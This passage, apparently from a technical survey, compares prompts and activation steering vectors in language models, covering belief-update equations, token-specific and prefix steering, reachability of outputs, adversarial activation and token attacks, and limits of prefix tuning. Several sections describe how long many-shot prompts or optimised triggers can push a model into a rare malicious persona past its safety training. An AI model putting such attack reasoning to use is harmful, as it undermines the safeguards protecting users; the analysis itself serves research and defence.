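A prompt and a vector can also work together. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families summarise conversations, news and scientific articles. They tried to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of each summary with a vector, a written instruction or both. The smallest Llama model's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for optimism raised it to 0.27. A vector with a strength of 1 raised it to 0.20, and doubling the strength raised it to 0.79. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective.

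The vectors damaged the summaries more than the instructions did. As the strength rose above about 2, the summaries first included made-up details that fit the steering target, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. A strong enough vector could therefore outweigh the article, even though the article was still in the prompt. The exception was toxicity, where the vector alone had almost no effect until it was strong enough to ruin the text, probably because of the models' safety training.

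Combining the steering vector with an instruction allowed a lower steering strength. Gemma 12B reached an average sentiment of about 0.5 in either direction at a strength of 0.5 with an instruction, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths, though it did more damage than steering alone at high ones. They relied mainly on automatic measures, which can miss subtle factual errors.

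### Activations from just before the behaviour

Some failures may come from reading the activations at the wrong point in the text. A natural way to make a model use emojis is to average its activations over answers full of emojis. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with several alternatives. The experiments kept the method of adding the vector fixed and varied only the text and positions the vector came from.

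The experiments used three instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The target behaviours included mentioning a concept, adopting a style, refusing a request and answering with nonsense. A steered answer counted as a success only if another model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

| Source text | Activations used | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
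| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction and question | Last token | 33.6% | 50.6% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| Instruction and question | Average of all tokens | 16.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 6.0% | 21.0% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average of all tokens | 23.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | Last token | 7.8% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
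| Answer only | Average of all tokens | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 19.8% |

On average, the best source for the steering vector was the last token of a prompt asking for emojis, just before the model started to answer. Answers full of emojis were the worst source. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do, while activations from finished text mostly reflect what has already happened. Averaging activations over an instruction, a question and an answer also worked well, and was slightly better for Qwen. They suggest this is because a model partway through an emoji-filled answer is also about to write more emojis.

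To separate the two explanations, they used tasks with a single short answer, such as giving the opposite of "big". Once the model has written "small", it has nothing left to prepare. In all three models, vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that already included it.

The activations before an answer also contain information about the question and the format, which has nothing to do with the target. Ye and colleagues remove it by running the model on the same final question and opening of the answer, without the instruction or examples, and subtracting the resulting activations. With simple averaging, this raised success on Gemma to 86.3%, compared with 60.1% for subtracting ordinary contrasting examples and 28.8% for subtracting nothing. On Llama the three figures were 54.6%, 34.8% and 16.8%. This probably helps for the same reason that subtracting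 "Hate" or a space helps in GPT-2, but here the subtracted prompt is a much closer match to the original.

These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so a user who chose both in advance would probably do worse. The result may explain part of AxBench's low scores for difference vectors, which were computed from activations averaged over texts that already contained the concept. Nobody seems to have rerun the benchmark with vectors taken earlier.

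Ye and colleagues did not test any base models. Their explanation still fits the incoherent wedding samples from GPT-2 XL, because the vector recorded at "wedding" made the model predict "ceremony" and "dress", the words that would have come next.

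## A common account of prompts and steering vectors

Braun and colleagues steered Gemma 12B's summaries towards optimism and needed only a third of the steering strength when they also gave the model a written instruction to be optimistic. The vector and the instruction seemed to change the same quantity. Bigelow and colleagues expressed this idea as an equation in a paper first posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They propose that prompts and steering vectors both change a model's belief in a concept, such as the persona of a psychopath. "Belief" here means the probability that the model's answers give to the concept, and doesn't imply that the model holds opinions. In terms of Bayes' rule, examples in the prompt supply evidence, while a steering vector changes the odds of the concept before any evidence is considered.

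### Examples and steering in one sum

In an invented case, let the log-odds that a model answers in a persona's voice be

log-odds = −4 + 0.4N + 0.5m

where N is the number of in-character examples in the prompt and m is the steering strength.

| Examples | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
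| 20 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

The odds cross even at 10 examples without steering, at 5 with steering strength m = 4, and at none with m = 8. Increasing m by 4 therefore has the same effect as adding five examples.

With a negative m, the same sum gives the steering needed to counteract a hostile prompt. Thirty examples of bad behaviour raise the log-odds to 8. A strength of −16 brings the odds back to even, and −24 restores the original probability of 1.8%. Every ten further examples require another 8 units of negative steering.

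The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted has a different term for the examples:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here a is the effect of one unit of steering, b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, and γ sets the weight of the evidence. The exponent is below one, so each new example adds less than the one before. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the balance tips:

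N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

For comparison with the invented case, we keep a = 0.5 and b = −4, use α = 0.5, and set γ to about 1.26 so that the unsteered model still tips at 10 examples.

| Steering strength | Tipping point, evidence adds in full | Tipping point, evidence grows as √N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −8 | 20 | 40 |
| −4 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

When each additional example adds less evidence than the last, steering moves the tipping point further, at least for negative strengths and small positive ones. It is also more likely to work against very long prompts. Completely cancelling 100 hostile examples takes a strength of −80 if evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, but about −25 if it grows as the square root of that number.

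### Tests on personas

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas that the model rarely adopts unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. "Yes" was the in-character answer to half of them, so a model that always answered "yes" would score no better than chance.

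Bigelow and colleagues computed each steering vector by contrastive activation addition and added it at layer 12, where steering worked best. They tried 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and steering strengths from −10 to 10. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They fitted the four constants separately for each persona. In each fit, they held out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest.

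Predictions and measurements correlated about equally well on Llama (0.98), Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98), Gemma-2-9B (0.97) and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which took on the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 for a task in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, but only 0.87 for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

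These correlations are less decisive than they look, because the measured probabilities run from almost 0 to almost 1, and any smooth S-shaped formula with its steep part in roughly the right place would correlate well with them. The paper tests no other formula. Most of the predictions are also for strengths between those already used in the fit. The constants have to be fitted again for each persona and model, so the equation can't predict how a new persona will respond. Predicting the tipping points is a more demanding test, and the predicted and measured points correlated at 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

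A plot of the model's behaviour against prompt length and steering strength shows two regions, in character and out of character, separated by a narrow band. Near the band, a small change in either input can change whether the model answers in character. The equation is continuous. In the invented case without steering, the first example raises the probability from 1.8% to 2.7% and the eleventh from 50% to 60%, although both add 0.4 to the log-odds. A developer who watches only the probabilities would still get little warning before the behaviour changes. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting the tipping point could help against many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving.

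The equation fits steering only over a limited range of strengths. On Llama, this range was −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Outside this range, the equation predicts near certainty, but the probability of an in-character answer drifted towards 50%, even with very long prompts.

This limits how much steering can cancel the effect of a hostile prompt. If the usable range in the invented case ended at −8, steering could offset at most ten examples under full addition. The measurements are consistent with this limit, since Llama stayed almost entirely in character after long prompts at every strength within the usable range.

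### Premises and objections

The equation assumes that a model represents a concept as one direction in its activations, that evidence adds in the log-odds, and that steering shifts the log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt.

The argument for a single direction assumes that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions. If a linear classifier can detect a concept from that activation, adding m copies of the concept's direction raises the concept's log-odds by m times a constant. But the direction's meaning may change as the context grows. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot discusses its own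 consciousness or claims to be a god.

Answers to general science questions stayed on the correct side of the classifier, but factual and non-factual answers to questions about the topic of the conversation switched sides. This happened even though the training data included prompts telling the model to give the opposite of the true answer, which should have ruled out a direction that only tracks the expected reply. A science fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues also report that steering along a direction can have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation, which no constant value of a can describe.

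They suggest that the conversation cues the model to play a role. That is close to a belief in a latent concept, so their results are stronger evidence against fixed directions than against belief updating. Bigelow and colleagues saw a related change when they computed a steering vector with one example in the prompt. It pointed in a noticeably different direction from the vector computed without examples. They fitted their equation using vectors from prompts without examples. Vectors computed with examples in the prompt had a weaker effect when scaled to the same length.

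The second premise, that evidence adds, holds only in a weakened form. If each in-character answer were independent evidence, the log-odds would grow in proportion to N. The account keeps this Bayesian structure but uses an exponent below 1, based on earlier measurements of how prediction improves with longer context. The equation also ignores the content and order of the examples, and in the experiments every example supported the persona. A trigger inside a news report is a harder case because the trigger and the report support different continuations.

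Whether steering really shifts the same quantity depends on what one measures. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. Steering with strength m then gives token z the probability

p(z | context, m) ∝ p(z | context) × exp( m × M(z) )

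where M(z) is the average log-probability of z after texts that express the concept, minus its average after texts that don't. This is the guidance formula again, with an average over many texts in place of the effect of one prompt.

In this model, the total probability of the concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve, as the belief account predicts. The probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, because nearly all the probability eventually goes to the tokens with the highest M(z). The probability of "cold" followed the same pattern in the hotel example as the guidance strength rose. The position of the peak depends on the context, so no single strength suits every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that tests on eleven language models, from a small GPT to modern ones, support their predictions. The belief equation could therefore predict a yes/no answer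 correctly and still predict the wording of a longer text poorly.

Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, tried to replace a writing task with a vector. In the original procedure, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plays one of 100 people, writes about a time they felt grateful or lacked control, and then answers questions. The replacement skips the writing and adds a vector computed from human texts. For gratitude, the vector matched the effect of the writing task at a strength of about 2.7 and overshot it at higher strengths. Fan concludes that whether the vector can replace the prompt depends on the measure. This is hard to explain if prompts and vectors change only one shared quantity, because a strength that matched the prompt on one measure should then match it on every other.

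Bigelow and colleagues also note that their equation fits averages better than raw data, so it may be wrong about any particular prompt. They mostly tested concepts with two possible answers and used only one way of building vectors. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. One explanation they offer is that steering can't change a model's belief in a concept the model doesn't represent.

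### Uneven pushes from a prompt

An instruction can raise the log-odds of a concept without changing the activations in the same way as a steering vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction changes the activations at each token. They had a model write an answer under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user. They then ran the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

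If the differences all had the same direction and length, the instruction would be equivalent to a constant steering vector, but in Llama-3.2-3B the lengths varied widely. The instruction acted strongly at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, and it barely changed many of the tokens in between.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore built a steering method that sets its own strength at each token:

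new activation = A + s × max(0, w · A + c) × z

Here A is the current activation, z is the steering vector and s is the overall strength. The learned numbers w and c determine how strongly the method acts on a given activation. In the version below, training adjusts w, c and z until the steered activations resemble those the instruction produces.

The table gives average scores for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), with each method's strength set so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. A higher score means a judge model found more of the trait.

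| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
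| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength from token to token helped every model when the methods acted on a single layer, but made little difference when they acted on all layers. Adding a constant vector at one layer makes the activations there less like the prompted ones than they would be without steering, but in later layers they come closer to the prompted pattern. The network apparently turns the constant addition into one that varies from token to token. So a prompt and a vector can differ in the middle of the network and still have similar effects on the answer, and the belief equation describes only those effects. Heyman and Vandeputte present their finding as complementary to the equation.

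Token-specific steering also outscored prompting on two subsets of AxBench, a benchmark where prompting came first in 2025. When applied in all layers, it scored 0.87 against 0.73 for prompting with Gemma-2-2B, and 1.12 against 1.08 with Gemma-2-9B. With the smaller model, however, steering made the answers less relevant.

However, a single direction was not enough for some formatting instructions. For several types, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones. Some of these instructions also take an argument, such as the number of sections to write, which one vector per instruction type can't express.

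The formatting results also allow a rough check on whether the effects of steering and prompting add in the log-odds. Heyman and Vandeputte report how often four models followed an instruction with neither method, with each alone and with both. The figures here are for token-specific steering in one layer, trained on the wording of successful answers rather than on activations. The fifth column shows the prediction if the two effects add.

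| Model | Neither | Steering | Instruction | Both, if log-odds add | Both, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 62.8% | 72.5% | 97% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 54.9% | 66.8% | 95% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 97% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 99% | 93.1% |

The combination outperformed either method alone on every model, but its effect was always smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Part of the shortfall may come from averaging over easy and hard instructions, since a few types that neither method handles well would lower the combined result. A vector trained to convey an instruction may also add less when that instruction is already in the prompt.

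### Steering only the start

A prompt comes before the answer, whereas most steering methods keep acting on every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked in *One Token Can Be Enough* when a change to an existing token could replace an added prompt token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention head gives the last word of a request a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and the other words a total weight of 6 and a value of 0. Adding a prompt word with a weight of 3 and a value of 6 makes the head's output (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 10 = 2. Steering could produce the same output without the extra word by changing the last word's weight to 4 and its value to 5.

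Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists for a single head if some change to the activation can alter how much attention the token gets without altering its value. The match is exact for one later position and for any others whose queries differ from that position's query only in certain directions. Outside that set, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts and steering more tokens both shrink the set. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, showed the same pattern. The proof holds everything else in the network fixed, so it doesn't show that prompts and vectors are equivalent while a model is generating text.

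It did suggest a practical method, prefix steering, which adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens. Activation addition in GPT-2 XL also changed only a few positions at the start. Zhu and Zhu compared prefixes of one and five tokens with steering throughout the answer, using four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. The five tasks covered safety, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem.

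The short prefixes often kept much of the control and did less harm to the models' accuracy on general or mathematical questions. Steering for longer sometimes gave stronger control but reduced accuracy more. Written instructions worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering worked better for safety and for giving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the plain-text instruction was harder to follow because the models tend to box their answers.

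Steering every token alters keys and values throughout the key-value history. This could explain some of the drawbacks of steering for longer, although the experiments didn't isolate this effect. Zhu and Zhu also cite related work on connecting prompts and steering vectors. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves steering by intervening in attention.

The formatting results are the most surprising, because all of the model's reasoning comes between the steered token and the final answer. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the intervention may set up a lasting state, something like a belief, or may change the first words, which then act as context for the rest. Their experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

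One could test how steering affects the format of the final answer by stopping the model just before that answer, erasing the key-value history and running the same text through the network again without steering. If the model still uses the requested format, the generated text is enough to produce the effect. If it returns to its usual format, the effect depended on the altered keys and values.

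## How much control a prompt or a steering vector can exert

Zhu and Zhu steered a single token and changed the format of the answer the model wrote after it finished reasoning. One token had a lot of influence here, but only over one simple property of the text. A full account of control must cover which outputs a prompt or vector can produce, how much input a particular output requires, and what gets worse as a result. The answers can differ widely. For example, a six-token trigger can set the theme of a text even if it is far too short to dictate a sentence.

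### Which tokens a short prompt can reach

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to push a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues applied it to language models in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). They started from a fixed text of 8 to 32 Wikipedia tokens and used a search program to find a prompt of up to k tokens to put in front of it. An output is reachable if some such prompt makes the model produce it by greedy decoding.

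Their experiments tested three open models, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, with prompts of up to ten tokens and outputs of one token. They used GCG to search for prompts of four tokens or more.

| Target token | Share reached |
| --- | --- |
| The token that really came next | over 97% in all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | over 85% in all three models |
| Any token, drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46% in Falcon-7B |

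The real next token is often one of the model's top guesses already, which makes the 97% success rate less impressive. When the target tokens were drawn from the whole vocabulary, the search failed on more than half of them. Among the tokens it did reach, the initially unlikely ones needed about as many prompt tokens as the likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the model's top prediction with four or fewer prompt tokens. A token's low probability in one context is therefore weak evidence that a short prefix can't make it the top prediction.

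All these shares are lower bounds, since a better search might succeed where this one failed. To show that an output is truly out of reach takes a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues have one for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position combines a part from the fixed text with a part from the prompt. If the fixed text alone would push the output away from the target, the prompt has to cancel that push. A prompt of k tokens can't do so if

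size of the push away from the target > k × γ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of a token's vector. With a push of 6 and γ = 2, one or two tokens are too few. Three or more might work, but the theorem doesn't promise it, and it gives no number for a model with many layers.

The number of possible prompts also limits control over longer outputs. Under greedy decoding, each prompt added to a given text leads to exactly one continuation. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257 times as many seven-token continuations as six-token prompts, and six-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,257 of those continuations. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for sampled text. Being able to produce any chosen text therefore takes at least about one prompt token per output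 token.

### Bits in and bits out

Actual models need far more input than that minimum. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025; first posted December 2023) measured how much. Its main experiments changed activations rather than words. They used a gradient search that could add any numbers to the vectors at the first a positions, just after the embedding step, to try to make the model produce t chosen tokens. Both the context and the targets were random tokens, so nothing the model had learned made the targets likely.

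In eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the longest sequence the search could dictate grew in proportion to the number of positions it controlled:

t_max = κ × a

Fort calls κ the attack multiplier. It was about 24 for Pythia-70M, so changing one position dictated about 24 tokens. The calculation in bits goes like this:

1. A vector in this model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in all.
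2. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.
3. Dictating 24.2 tokens therefore fixes about 378 bits of output.
4. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives about 22 input bits for each output bit.

At one input bit per output bit, a single position could have dictated about 525 tokens. (The paper at one point gives the number of possible vectors as 2 to the power 2,048, but its table agrees with 8,192 bits.)

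| Model | Width | Tokens dictated per position (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

The abstract reports a stable range of about 16 to 25 bits across model families, but this fits only the Pythia models. Phi-1 has the same width as Pythia-1.4B but needed three times as many bits, so width can't be the only factor. The calculation also assumes that a network uses all 16 bits of each number, which Fort doubts.

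The word "dictate" can also overstate this control, because Fort defines t_max as the length at which half of the target tokens come out right. In real generation, one wrong token would change the context for everything after it, so reliable dictation stops at a shorter length. In most of the runs, the search also controlled every position in the context, so no other text could counteract its effect.

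Changing only part of a vector reduced the effect in proportion. In a model of width 1,024, Fort changed 25 numbers in the vector at the first word of "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =", and the model continued with "turtle". When Fort could change all 1,024 numbers, the model produced a 40-token poem. One change can also produce a different target text in each of several contexts, but the number of tokens it can control is divided among them. In Pythia-1.4B, changing the vector at one position controlled 124 tokens in a single context but only 17 in each of eight contexts.

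### Why tokens give less control

Fort replaced tokens at the start of random 40-token contexts in Pythia-70M. The search tried the whole vocabulary at each position in turn and kept the best token. Getting halfway to success took 11.7 replaced tokens for a target of one token, 16.7 for two and 33.4 for four. Fort summarises this as roughly 8 replaced tokens per target token, although the first target token clearly takes more.

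An activation vector thus controlled about 200 times as much output as a token did. This advantage came from the larger space a search can explore, since a vector offers 8,192 bits of choice and a token only 15.6, a ratio of 525. Measured per bit, the gap is much smaller and favors tokens. The token attack needed 8.3 input bits per output bit, and the activation attack needed 21.7, or 2.6 times as many. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, the 2023 version of the paper, had put the two within a factor of 2. Tokens may have been more efficient because the model learned from them and never encountered arbitrary vectors in training.

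Bhargava and colleagues' results agree surprisingly well with Fort's, given that Falcon-7B is a hundred times as large as Pythia-70M. Bhargava and colleagues reached 46% of uniformly sampled targets on Falcon-7B with up to ten tokens, and Fort's search reached half on Pythia-70M with 11.7.

Making a model produce likely text takes much less input than making it produce random tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues needed only about one prompt token per output token, but their targets were continuations that the model had already produced from ordinary text. Setting only the theme takes even less. Choosing one kind of text out of a hundred requires log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. A six-token trigger carries about 94 bits, which at Fort's rate for tokens would control about 11 bits of output. If GPT-2 behaves like Pythia-70M, that is enough to choose the theme but not enough to dictate one random token.

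### Control from a distance

Fort also put random tokens between the altered position and the output in Pythia-70M. The attack multiplier stayed at about 24 up to 100 tokens of separation, then fell linearly with the logarithm of the distance, by about 12 for each tenfold increase. At 2,000 tokens, nearly the full length of the model's context window, one position still controlled about 8 tokens.

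An activation vector can lose two thirds of its strength and still exert strong control, but a short token trigger has little to lose.

### What a prefix can't change

Developers can also put learned vectors in front of a user's text. A soft prompt uses these vectors in place of token embeddings, while a prefix supplies them at every layer. Any ordinary prompt can be rewritten as a soft prompt and any soft prompt as a prefix, but not the reverse, so prefixes are the most powerful of the three. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) studied the limits of prefixes in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*.

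Their argument starts from the attention formula. Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight that position i gives to position j in the user's text. A prefix vector adds a term to the total by which the softmax divides, but it leaves the scores between the user's tokens unchanged. If the prefix takes a share pᵢ of the attention, then

new weight on position j = (1 − pᵢ) × Aᵢⱼ

new output at position i = pᵢ × v + (1 − pᵢ) × old output

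where v is the value vector of the prefix. Take a word that gives three earlier words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. A prefix that takes half leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The prefix can drown out the text and push the output towards v, but it can't make the word attend to the third word more than to the first. Retraining the weights can, because it changes the scores themselves.

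In an example from Petrov and colleagues, a small transformer had learned to sort numbers in ascending order, so it attended to the smallest numbers first. Retraining taught it to sort in descending order, but adding a prefix did not, because the model kept attending to the zeros.

A longer prefix can push the model's activations in more directions. But in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the model divided its attention among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input, so most of those directions went unused. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) also found that performance rose with prefix length only up to a point, 200 for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, and then dropped slightly.

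A single vector has room to specify many different outputs, so lack of room doesn't explain the limits on its control. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it gave 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without trying to find them all. They also designed a transformer in which one vector can produce any sequence, because the vector stores the answer and the network looks it up. A model trained on ordinary text doesn't work this way. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

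The formula describes one layer with a fixed input. It holds exactly in the first attention layer, but the prefix changes that layer's output, so attention between the user's words can shift in later layers. The limit also doesn't apply to PPLM and activation addition, which alter the activations of the user's own tokens and so can change which word gets the most attention.

Other work supports the broader conclusion that a fixed network limits what learned vectors can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that soft prompts can't make a single-layer transformer with fixed weights memorise certain datasets, including one in which two examples share a token. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tests networks trained to predict flips of coins with random biases. Such a network learns to estimate a coin's bias from the flips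 so far. If a new task has only two possible coins, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time, the right prediction for another head after ten in a row is 80%, but the network's estimate is 11 in 12, or 92%. Adding flips to the prompt shifts the estimate but doesn't convey that only two biases are possible. In the experiments, learned vectors improved the predictions but couldn't make them optimal, and changing the network's weights allowed more flexibility.

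### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Safety training usually makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its theoretical framework, that if a behaviour has a non-zero probability, some prompt can trigger it, and that the probability of success rises with prompt length. As practical support, it cites jailbreaks in which ChatGPT users tricked the model into acting as a malicious persona.

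The earlier calculation about rants and news reports suggests how this could happen. Suppose a model is a mixture of a well-behaved persona and a malicious one, and the malicious one starts with a probability of one in a million, or log-odds of −13.8. If each sentence in the malicious style adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the two personas are about equally likely after 28 sentences, and the malicious one has a probability of 99% after 37. If training made the malicious persona another thousand times less likely at the start, the attacker would need only 14 more sentences.

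Requiring a non-zero probability excludes almost nothing, since the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Top-k and top-p sampling do remove unlikely tokens, which can block a particular word but is less likely to block a behaviour that can be expressed in many common words.

The calculation depends much more on the evidence continuing to add up. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence from examples grows more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew as the square root, the attacker in this example would need about 760 sentences instead of 28, and GPT-2's window holds only about 50 sentences of 20 tokens. If the evidence levelled off completely, no number of sentences would be enough. Other text in the prompt can also add evidence for the well-behaved persona. And a model trained to refuse when it encounters malicious text might become less likely to misbehave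 with each sentence, in which case the calculation has the wrong sign.

Existing experiments partly support the theorem. Bigelow and colleagues brought out rare personas with long prompts, but the optimised triggers of Meade and colleagues had little effect on Llama2-13B-Chat. A failed attack can't refute the theorem, because a longer prompt might have worked. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on how long the prompt has to be for a particular model.

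A prompt can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a prompt of limited length achieves a given loss, even for a single question and answer. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time. This gives developers little protection, because the proof concerns the worst case and uses a specially constructed transformer. On ordinary models, Bhargava and colleagues found working prompts for most of the likely targets they tried.

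Yu and colleagues also calculate how many examples a search needs to guarantee that its results carry over to new inputs. The number is proportional to the prompt's length. For a six-token prompt in GPT-2's vocabulary, their formula gives about 58,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new inputs is within ten percentage points of the rate in the search. Wallace and colleagues used only thirty target statements in their later searches. A trigger can still generalise without such a guarantee, but its success during the search doesn't prove that it will.

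### Very short and very long prompts

Yu and colleagues find that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's average effect per token shrinks towards zero. When the prompt is much longer than the question and the answer, any two questions of the same length that end in the same token get nearly the same answer. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". If eight such questions have eight different right answers, the model can give the right answers an average probability of at most one in eight.

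Both results occur because attention is diluted as the text grows. Attention scores have a maximum size, so the softmax has to spread its weight over more tokens. How soon this matters depends on the model. A token whose score is 10 higher than all the others gets 96% of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens and 18% when there are 100,000. The theorems guarantee that the effect appears at some length, but that length may be far beyond GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens. Yu and colleagues describe their experiments as minimal demonstrations.

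The result for short prompts is also limited, because it only compares the model's predictions for one fixed answer with and without the prompt. It doesn't measure the effect on generated text, where the model's own first words can keep a theme going for hundreds of tokens after the prompt's direct effect has faded.

Yu and colleagues recommend keeping a prompt's length in proportion to the answer's length. They prove that such prompts can avoid both problems, but only for some transformers and tasks.

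### The cost of control

Pushing a model harder usually costs more than it gains. In the example "I love my", raising the logit of "job" shows the pattern.

| Added to the logit | Probability of "job" | Gain in percentage points | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.7% | | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 4.9 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 20.6% | 11.9 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 41.4% | 32.7 | 0.385 |

Each time the steering strength doubles, the divergence from the original model per percentage point gained also about doubles. In general, for small changes, the gain grows in proportion to the strength and the divergence grows with its square. The first points gained therefore add little divergence, and each further point adds more.

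*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence from the original model, where the reward is a score for how well an output fits human preferences. A very simple method, best-of-N, came close to this limit on a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset. It draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, much as PPLM's reranking step does. Its KL divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for ten samples and 3.6 for a hundred. But the limit assumes a perfect reward score. An imperfect score can rise while the text gets worse, as happened when PPLM produced repetitive text that its classifier scored highly.

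KL divergence also doesn't show which abilities get worse. Zhu and Zhu measured this in OLMo 3 7B by comparing its safety on harmful requests with its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they steered every token, increasing the steering strength made the model only slightly safer but much less accurate.

A higher strength at one position can partly replace steering at many. For one attention head, Zhu and Zhu derive the strength that comes closest to the same output:

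strength at one position = strength at many × (attention on all steered positions / attention on the one)

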